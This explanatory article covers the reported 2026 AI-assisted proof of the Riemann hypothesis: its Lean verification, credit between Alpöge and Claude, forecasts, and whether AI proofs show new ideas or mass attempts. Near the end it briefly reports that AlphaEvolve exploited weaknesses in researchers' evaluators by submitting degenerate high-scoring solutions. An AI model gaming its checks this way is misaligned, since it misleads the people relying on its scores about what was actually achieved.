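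Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a "toy setting", a much simpler problem. One of these approaches was already "new and shocking". He then guided the work to a situation in number theory that resembled the toy setting, where Claude "began to leave me in awe". He says Claude surprised him in this way tens of times, but he describes only one of those steps, which concerns a number in the middle of the argument.

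### How the argument works

The proof grew out of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an easier version of the hypothesis. That version concerns the number of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 when only remainders after division by a prime number q matter. There are about q solutions, and the easier version limits the difference from q to 2√q. If q is 10,007, the number of solutions is within 200 of 10,007.

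Stepanov's method for finding an upper limit on the number of solutions, N, works roughly as follows:

1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, but not zero everywhere. Make each of these zeros count m times, in the way that x² has a double zero at x = 0. The number m is the multiplicity, and calculus provides a test for it, because the first m − 1 derivatives must also be zero.
2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. Therefore m × N ≤ D.
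3. The polynomial can have a degree of about mq + am² + bq, where a and b are fixed numbers. Dividing by m gives N ≤ q + am + bq/m.
4. A larger m makes the last term smaller but the middle term larger. The best choice is m ≈ √q, which makes the total error about √q.

The first step does not carry over to whole numbers, because you can't differentiate a whole number such as 7. Alpöge and Claude replaced that step with a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another, and each lift in the chain imitates some of the multiplicity in Stepanov's proof.

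Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a million lifts when X is a trillion. Here X is the cutoff in the von Mangoldt sum, which the proof estimates. The sum adds log p for every prime p up to X, and again for each higher power of p up to X. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that this sum differs from X by only about √X, apart from a slowly growing factor.

Alpöge thought this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he added, "what else could it be?" Stepanov's best multiplicity was about √q, so by analogy you would expect a length of √X. The suggestion seems less surprising once you have the analogy, and getting such a long chain to work was presumably the greater achievement.

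Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since published a draft explanation of the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the argument connects the primes with theta functions and with elliptic curves, which are equations like the one above. A central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large. A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000 in size, so the two requirements conflict. Stepanov's proof has a similar conflict, because a polynomial with many zeros must have a high degree.

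| | Stepanov's proof | Alpöge and Claude's proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Solutions of an equation | Primes up to X, weighted by their logarithms |
| Source of multiplicity | Derivatives | A chain of theta lifts |
| Amount needed | About √q | About √X lifts |
| What creates the conflict | Many zeros, limited degree | High divisibility, limited size |

This outline leaves out most of the difficulty, and some details may change. In a footnote, Alpöge warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

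### Four questions about the Lean proof

Checking a very long proof used to take years. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres in 1998, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which lasted from 2003 to 2014. The Riemann proof was already written in Lean, so outside experts certified it in a day.

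On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask of any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to the Riemann hypothesis proof.

The first question is whether the formal statement is right. Alpöge used the existing definition in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in 2025, rather than writing his own. In one line, it defines the hypothesis as the claim that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

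Dozens of people have compiled the code, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT found no errors in any of the files. The compiled proof exports to a single file of about 61.6 gigabytes. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that when Sutherland rebuilt it on a machine with no network connection, the result was identical to the last byte.

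The third question is whether the code proves exactly the Mathlib statement. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that it does, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so neither Alpöge nor Claude can have assumed the hypothesis somewhere in the 17 million lines.

Finally, the proof might exploit a flaw in Lean itself. A small program called the kernel checks each logical step, and people have found bugs in it before. Programmers have therefore written other kernels from scratch. Lean (2026) explains that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

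Sutherland ran several proof checkers. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its computing limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers read an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect them.

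On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in a joint statement, endorsed by the organisations that develop both, "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct". Two more of Sutherland's checks were still running the next day, but the official Lean kernel had already accepted every file separately. Rubinstein repeated the checks at Waterloo and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland put the chance of a hidden problem at "approximately zero".

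This is better evidence than mathematicians have for most published theorems, whose proofs a few referees read once. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat these checks, so they don't depend on trusting Anthropic.

### What the proof covers

The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe how primes are distributed among groups, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Large parts of number theory and some results in computing depended on this version.

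The proof does not cover certain broader families. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some of them. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three theorems from the literature, and by the start of December nobody had confirmed that the code states them correctly.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a two-year wait after publication, and Alpöge had not published a paper. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, nevertheless called the announcement one of "historic significance", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

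### Was the proof really 250,000 pages long?

Alpöge wrote in his note that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language, and many news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he wrote on X that the figure was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he published only the Lean code because he did not want a "slop writeup" attached to this problem and could not produce a readable one. He admitted that the code was "full of garbage obviously" but said that it compiles.

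He was right about the garbage. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a 76,000-line version, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same five theorems and has passed independent checks. They also published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Most of the original code was unnecessary, so its length is a poor measure of the proof's difficulty.

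People have begun to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. One project has published a 1,687-page explanation, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared another of 1,155 pages. Both relied heavily on AI, and no independent mathematician has reviewed either in full. According to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha expects that mathematicians could eventually produce a readable proof of fewer than 10,000 pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000.

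Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Rubinstein's draft was a first step towards helping people understand it.

### How much of the work was Claude's?

Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He is the only source for this, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic declined to comment. The announcement did not say which version of Claude he used, as IBTimes Australia noted, and Alpöge published no record of his conversations with Claude that would let outsiders reconstruct the work. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts Claude made or what they cost.

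Anthropic was more open about its August result on the zeta function. That paper lists Claude as its author (Claude, 2026) and states on the first page that "the argument and its verification are the author's". It also has an appendix on how the result was discovered, and the Riemann proof has nothing comparable.

The timing also raised suspicions, because Alpöge posted his note the day after Anthropic went public. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected any cynical explanation. The announcement came too late to raise the offering price, but it could have influenced investors afterwards.

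Alpöge's praise for Claude is more believable because he admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, the highly symmetrical functions involved in the theta lifts. He is unlikely to have devised a part of the argument that he cannot yet fully follow. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Alpöge had little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission.

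It is harder to tell whether Claude needed Alpöge. Claude's August attempt on the hypothesis, guided by an employee who is not a mathematician, failed. The later attempt was directed by an expert, built on OpenAI's October work, and may also have used a better model. Any of these could explain why it succeeded.

Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. On Morris and colleagues' proposed scale of autonomy, Claude seems to have started as a collaborator and finished as an expert that drove the work while a person guided it.

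The proof is strong evidence that a leading mathematician working with Claude can solve a problem that generations of mathematicians could not. It is weaker evidence that Claude alone surpasses them, because a person chose the problem and, by his own account, the analogy that led to the solution.

### A proof without AI?

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page manuscript on the same problem appeared online. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. He began in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford under Conrad. Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and they had planned to spend another year on it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*.

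Masullo wants to prove the hypothesis for Hecke L-functions, a larger family that includes the Dirichlet L-functions covered by Alpöge and Claude's proof. His approach is also completely different. He starts from a formula that relates a function's zeros to arithmetical data, and hopes to use it to work out where the zeros can be.

The manuscript is not yet a proof. On page 522, Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. He said the draft was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". Conrad told The New York Times that the draft was credible and had no major gaps. Ravi Vakil, another Stanford mathematician, posted it on his blog, but about eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy works.

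If Masullo's argument holds, one person has proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, so the problem was within reach of the best humans. Claude's advantage would then look more like speed than better thinking, since six weeks is about a hundredth of twelve years. That ratio is rough, because many copies of Claude may have run at once and Alpöge brought years of training to the work.

If Masullo fixes the argument with ideas from an AI, or from Alpöge and Claude's proof, it will no longer show what a person could have done alone. If the argument fails, that will show only that one mathematician's approach did not work.

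### The forecasts that failed

Very few people expected a proof in 2026. On 16 October, 35 days before the announcement, Tao said that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050 as a possible date. A week before the proof, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it was still in the 2040s. thezvi notes that many users do not update their forecasts, so their real expectations may have been somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

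The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, whether another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year, and they gave it a 10% chance. That forecast was less wrong than Tao's or Metaculus's, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

Claude did much worse when someone asked it how likely a proof was within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". It did not consider that the question itself might be a sign that a proof already existed.

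Some people did better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. One winning bet could easily be luck, especially since the proof came less than six weeks before the deadline.

Within about a week of the announcement, the odds on a betting market that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, is the question of whether every puzzle whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. thezvi thought that 5% had been too low but that the new odds were an overreaction.

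## Do the AI proofs contain ideas beyond those of the best mathematicians?

Most of the ideas that experts have recognised in the AI proofs so far were already known, but nobody had managed to put them together before. The Riemann proof may contain something deeper, but at the start of December 2026 nobody understood it well enough to say.

AI could surpass the best mathematicians by searching and remembering more than they can, or by having ideas they would not have had. Chess and Go provide an example of each. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining far more positions than he could. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, and people still talk about its 37th move in the second game, which expert commentators at first took for a mistake.

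### Known tools in a new combination

OpenAI's October proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8 combines existing ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see such a result in his lifetime, but he told Hindustan Times that the proof used "a lot of things that people had toyed with". He said those people had perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them.

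If the mathematicians lacked courage, the AI's advantage is that it will spend a long time on an approach that will probably fail. Having more foresight or mental capacity than they do would be much closer to what people mean by a better mind.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October release, separates the new tools in each proof from the old ones. It rates the 7/8 proof as "combination, leaning new". The proof has to estimate a sum, which it treats as one of a large family involving sixth powers. The standard inequality for such families is too weak, so the proof uses the symmetry of a theta function to turn the question about sixth powers into one about squares. Mathematicians already had a stronger inequality for squares. Both that inequality and the theta function came from earlier papers. The new step was to see that the theta function could make up for the weakness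 of the standard inequality.

These ratings come from AI readings of the papers, so they are only a rough guide. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that nobody has a systematic way to judge whether a correct proof is new. Checking whether the theorem is in Mathlib doesn't work, because Mathlib omits many published results as well as trivial statements nobody has bothered to write down.

Combining existing ideas can also be a great idea. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem through a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms that others had conjectured, and his proof is no less admired for it. Terence Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need new mathematics or an unknown connection between existing areas. So it is more useful to ask whether people would have found the same combination with normal time and help.

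Edward Witten remarked in Mint that ten people like Tadeusz Balaban would have finished the existence proof for Yang–Mills theory by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof did not require ideas beyond those of the best mathematicians, and OpenAI's model did work that nine more people like Balaban could have done. Its advantage would be in numbers and stamina, which is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence.

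Nobody can test Witten's claim, though, and the field could not simply have hired nine more people like Balaban, since it had produced only one in forty years. Witten also made the claim while OpenAI was still keeping the written proof private, so other experts could not check whether the model had added an important idea.

The best evidence that a person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI was Alessandro Masullo's 940-page manuscript, but that evidence is now much weaker. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated the manuscript into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo has not proved that step, though he may still find a way to.

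### A map of five proofs

Mathematicians often say that AI proofs draw on more fields than human ones. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, tried to measure this with Claude's help. His method has three steps:

1. Sort about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics by their titles and topics.
2. Assign each file in a Lean proof to one of those fields, based on the name of the file and the names of the results in it. Every definition, lemma and theorem in the file then counts as a step in that field.
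3. Calculate how many fields the steps cover and how often a step in one field uses a step from another.

The number of fields depends on how evenly a proof's steps are spread among them. A proof with its steps split equally among four fields scores 4, while one with nearly all its steps in one field scores close to 1, even if the rest fall in three others.

Zador compared two proofs found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis and of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, with three found by people: the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem about Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Tao, Timothy Gowers and two colleagues proved in 2023. The Riemann proof had the most fields, 12, and the highest share of links between different fields, 29%.

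Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated the whole map from text and Lean code. He also used a rougher method to assign fields for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes, so he measured only three proofs in the same way, one from AI and two from people.

The number of fields a proof draws on also depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is connected to many parts of mathematics, so a human proof might have drawn on a dozen fields too. A fairer test would compare AI and human proofs of the same theorem.

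Lean code can be misleading as well. Most of the code that Alpöge first released was unnecessary, and unnecessary code can add fields that the argument doesn't need. The code also doesn't always come from whoever found the proof. In September, according to The Indian Express, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean code formalizing a simplified version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The map is therefore weak evidence that AI proofs are broader, and even weaker evidence for Zador's explanation that Claude searched by brute force, as Deep Blue did. He describes a proof as a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. But if each step of a 100-step proof had only ten possible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ paths, far more than any computer could try, so a successful search needs good judgement about which paths to ignore.

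In June 2025 Tao thought AI lacked this judgement, which he called a mathematical "sense of smell", according to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. He said that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero had something like it for chess and Go. It is hard to see how the models of autumn 2026 could have found such long proofs without acquiring some of it, which would make them more like AlphaGo than Deep Blue in that respect.

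### Was there a move 37?

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37 moment". He expects people to remember it as the point when they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The comparison would be exact only if the proof contained a correct step that experts would have rejected or never considered.

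Keating's first impression gives this some support. He thought the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients" from the familiar ones in OpenAI's October result. But he said so within days of the release, when only a four-page note and 17 million lines of code were available. The ingredients could also differ from OpenAI's and still be known to specialists. For example, the proof starts from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument.

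Alpöge's account is consistent with both new ideas and breadth. He says that Claude left him in awe many times, which suggests ideas he would not have had himself. But the part of his note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* also describes "an astounding amount of mathematics", far more than he had imagined the proof would need. He also describes seeing all of number theory "brought together", and both descriptions sound like breadth. The one step he describes, the length of the chain of theta lifts, seemed natural to him once he had seen it. AlphaGo's move, by contrast, looked wrong when it appeared, and people worked out later why it was good.

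James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work on prime numbers, told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. But he said it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics".

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is so far a better candidate for a move 37. Experts have understood it, so they can say what they had missed. Like AlphaGo, the model succeeded with an option available to everyone. It looked for a counterexample, which most experts had neglected to do because they believed the conjecture.

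A proof can be unfamiliar without being deep. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. It measures how similar two proofs are by the earlier propositions they cite. Proofs from separate AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and the pattern held across different models. Students have learned these theorems for more than two thousand years, so the AI didn't need exceptional ability to prove them in its own way. Some of the strangeness of the Riemann proof may likewise come from how AI writes proofs.

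### What mathematicians want besides proofs

Many mathematicians hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come from theory building, which means creating concepts and frameworks that explain why results hold. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers. Before that concept existed, nobody could subtract three from two. Inventing it solved that problem and made a whole class of sums easy.

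*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), which grew out of Tao's July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, explains why people came to judge mathematics by the problems it solved. Tao says mathematicians also want to develop theories, understand the world, train students and create things of lasting beauty. In the past, these goals advanced together. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, which other researchers took up and which eventually reached textbooks. A solved problem was therefore a good sign that progress on the other goals would follow.

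It is a worse sign once a machine can produce the solution alone. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. He breaks the work of solving a problem into five stages:

1. Find a proof.
2. Verify that it is correct.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Get other mathematicians to digest and accept it, usually through refereeing and publication.
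5. Make it part of the standard theory of the field.

Tao calls the last stage canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it with related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He thinks this stage is the slowest, the most valuable and the least suited to AI. He also points out that AI models learned mathematics from the textbooks and theories this process produced.

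AI was still weak at exposition, the third stage, when Tao wrote in August. He found that AI proofs often devoted pages to trivial details and covered the most original parts only briefly. Polished writing can also hide useful information, such as where a proof is difficult. Human authors reveal this when they apologise for an awkward step or prove a lemma with unusual care. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his hard-to-read papers.

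Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured a related weakness in formal proofs. A lemma saves space because you can prove it once and then use it many times. Aryal compared each proof with a version that has no lemmas and repeats every argument in full wherever it is used, then calculated how much of the possible saving the real proof achieved. AI-written proofs achieved 31% and the human proofs in Mathlib 73%. Among proofs that used no automated tools, the figures were 55% for AI and 86% for humans.

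Writing a good reusable lemma is theory building on a small scale, so these figures suggest that AI does less of it. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Mathlib's contributors write for a shared library and revise its proofs so that others can use them. An AI system that only has to produce code that passes the checker does not need to make its proofs reusable.

Mathematicians also have to choose which problems to work on. In a talk at Caltech on 9 October, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. According to The Indian Express, he thinks failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the eventual solution. He called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics.

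*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the ability to recognise important questions at the centre of research. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Nobody yet knows whether an AI could pose a question as good as Riemann's, and finding out could take decades, since the value of Riemann's question only became clear through the mathematics that developed around it. McBurnett reports that Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect AI to help by "enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". Etingof has worked part-time as a consultant for Anthropic since July.

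Tao's five stages don't settle whether AI has better ideas than people. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that they describe what happens to mathematics once somebody has a claim to prove, and leave the creative part unexamined. A routine calculation and a highly original argument would both count as finding a proof. Tao also set the question of capability aside and asked what mathematicians should value. AI could therefore find better proofs than any human and still do the harm he describes.

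His low expectations for AI in the later stages may also soon be out of date. Within ten days of the Riemann announcement, AI had done much of the work of explaining the proof. McBurnett reports that Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini wrote a 265-page explanation under the direction of Michael Rubinstein, who then produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account, which lists the steps still taken on trust. In both cases, a mathematician decided what needed explaining.

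### Has anyone built on an idea from AI?

If AI has had important new ideas, mathematicians should be able to use them. The clearest examples so far are techniques and mathematical objects. AI-generated definitions or conjectures that a field has adopted are harder to find.

The closest case to an AI making a conjecture is from 2021. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how machine learning helped mathematicians find new results about knots and about representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices. In the work on knots, people supplied the concepts, and a model showed that some of a knot's properties could predict another. The mathematicians then worked out why, turned the pattern into a precise statement and proved it.

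Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, in a space where each coordinate has only three possible values. The result improved a known bound but does not show why cap sets can be so large.

In 2026 mathematicians began to reuse techniques from AI proofs. The most important example is the unit distance proof. It uses larger and larger number fields, a technique that helped four mathematicians disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture a week later.

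In August, Claude showed that about 67% of the relevant zeros of the zeta function are on the critical line. This result had a more gradual influence. Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours because it was "too complicated", according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. He read the human papers that Claude had drawn on instead, and realised that one extra condition on the equations would make much of the complicated mathematics unnecessary. His shorter proof gave the same percentage and also showed that at most 11% of the zeros are both off the line and not simple (a simple zero counts only once).

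Maynard told Live Science that Claude's proof contained new ideas that dealt more directly with the problem, and that Lamzouri's version made the subject conceptually clearer. Lamzouri's version is closer to what Tao calls the right proof, although Claude's came first. Lamzouri compared Claude to big machines that dig up treasure at an archaeological site, whereas people work carefully because they want to know how the treasure got there.

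Others have taken the subject further. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites Lamzouri's paper and one by Knausgård that raised the share of zeros known to be both simple and on the critical line to 67.35%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since shown that all the nontrivial zeros are on the line. But the hypothesis doesn't determine whether they are simple, so the results on simplicity still matter.

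OpenAI's 7/8 result led to new papers even faster. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cites one improvement dated 8 October, two days after OpenAI released its proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarises the original 199-page argument in about 30 pages before extending it. These papers appeared so quickly that AI may well have helped with them. They are therefore stronger evidence that the method can be extended than they are that people have learned from it.

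These cases show that AI proofs can give experts ideas they want to use. Strong human papers do this too, so it isn't evidence that the AI proofs contain ideas beyond those of the best mathematicians. The unit distance proof comes closest to being such evidence, because its central technique was useful elsewhere and specialists had missed it for 80 years.

### Does it matter if nobody understands the proof?

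Tao thinks that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Alpöge said he could not yet have given such a talk. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, asked in The Indian Express whether a theorem "in the woods" counts as proven if nobody can understand the proof.

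Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, also thinks the goal is understanding, but he defended Alpöge. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he used Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. He argued that Alpöge had found the book with the proof in it and taken it off the shelf, but had not claimed to have written it in the traditional way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote.

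The library image makes Alpöge and Claude's achievement sound too easy. Almost every book in such a library is nonsense, and finding the right one is as hard as writing it, because you have to specify every letter to say which book you want.

Tao and Sundararajan have good reasons to want a proof to do more than show that a theorem is true. But their objection concerns how much a proof is worth to mathematicians, and even a proof worth little to them can have been beyond their ability to find. If the task is to prove the theorem, Alpöge and Claude did it and the best mathematicians had not, but by December nobody had finished the separate task of explaining why the primes behave as they do.

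People's failure to follow the proof doesn't by itself show that it came from a superior mind, because people also fail to follow arguments that are badly written. Bostrom's dog can't follow a game of bridge because its owners are so much cleverer, and it will never find a simpler version of the game. But Lamzouri, who couldn't get through Claude's August paper, had a simpler proof of the same result by September.

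A proof can also be very hard to find but easy to follow. Nobody had found the unit distance proof in 80 years, yet nine mathematicians understood and simplified it within days. If AI does have better ideas than people, some of them may be just as easy to follow once found. Mathematicians' failure to follow an AI proof would be much stronger evidence of ideas beyond theirs if it lasted for years, even after skilled people had tried to explain the proof.

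A proof's length is weak evidence of how deep its ideas are. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but it had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. Humans have also produced very long proofs, such as the classification of the finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of symmetry), which takes up more than 10,000 journal pages.

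A proof that remained long despite many attempts to shorten it would be stronger evidence of ideas beyond those of the best mathematicians. Zador suggests that people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads. If a theorem had no proof that small, a machine with a larger working memory would have a lasting advantage. The Riemann proof does not look like such a case yet, since its code shrank by more than 99% in five days.

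Alpöge expects the proof to become far simpler. He has argued that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the most important idea is a better set of concepts, which neither he nor Claude has found.

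## Does the advantage come from better thinking or from more attempts?

Better models seem to explain more of the 2026 results than extra attempts do, although OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on both. The two explanations are easy to confuse because a model that is bad at finding brilliant proofs can still produce one if it makes enough attempts.

### How repetition can pass for skill

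Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries. If its attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Repetition helps only when each attempt has a realistic chance of success. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 95% of the time. Someone who saw only the successful proof might think the model had mastered the problem, although it fails 99 times in 100. If the chance is one in a million, 300 attempts give only about a 0.03% chance of success, and reaching 95% would take about three million attempts.

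Making more attempts also helps only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about three of the 300 attempts are right. A checker that accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones would accept about 18 proofs, 15 of them wrong. Lean almost eliminates this problem in mathematics, which is one reason companies can let models try so often there.

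Repeated attempts by one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so they are not fully independent. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on FrontierMath Tier 4. It solved six problems each time, four of them in both runs, for a total of eight. The second run raised the share of problems solved from 13% to 17%, while a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38%.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the clearest case of a system that gets its results by proposing, scoring and selecting. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

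1. It picks earlier programs from a database, including some unusual ones as well as the best, and puts them in a prompt.
2. Two Gemini models propose changes to the code. The smaller one supplies many ideas quickly, and the larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each changed program and scores it.
4. Promising programs go into the database, so later prompts can build on them.

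Building on earlier programs is far more efficient than starting again each time. Suppose a better program needs ten changes, and the models have a one-in-ten chance of finding each. Finding all ten at once would take about ten billion attempts on average. If every correct change raises the score, AlphaEvolve can keep each one and look for the next, which takes about a hundred attempts in total. But the method only works when partial progress can be scored, and nobody knows how to do that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

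AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. Google DeepMind called the result the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. The mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon found a method that also needs 48 but works without complex numbers.

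Applying the 48-multiplication method repeatedly to larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's. Mathematicians had already lowered the exponent to 2.37 through theoretical arguments, and OpenAI claims 2.25 in its October release. Those lower exponents come from proofs about matrices of any size, whereas AlphaEvolve's evaluator could test only matrices of a fixed size. So propose-and-score search found a small improvement in a specific case, and the larger advance needed a different kind of reasoning.

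Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In one, it showed that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The 20% rate was far above AI's success rate on Erdős problems at the time, but Google DeepMind had chosen problems whose scores could improve in small steps.

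In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner later used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and again improved several of the best known answers. They also found that it exploited weaknesses in their evaluators, for example by submitting degenerate solutions that earned a high score. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, a similar system, improved on a known arrangement of 26 circles in a square with only about 150 candidate programs, so choosing well what to try next can replace many attempts.

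### What the proofs cost

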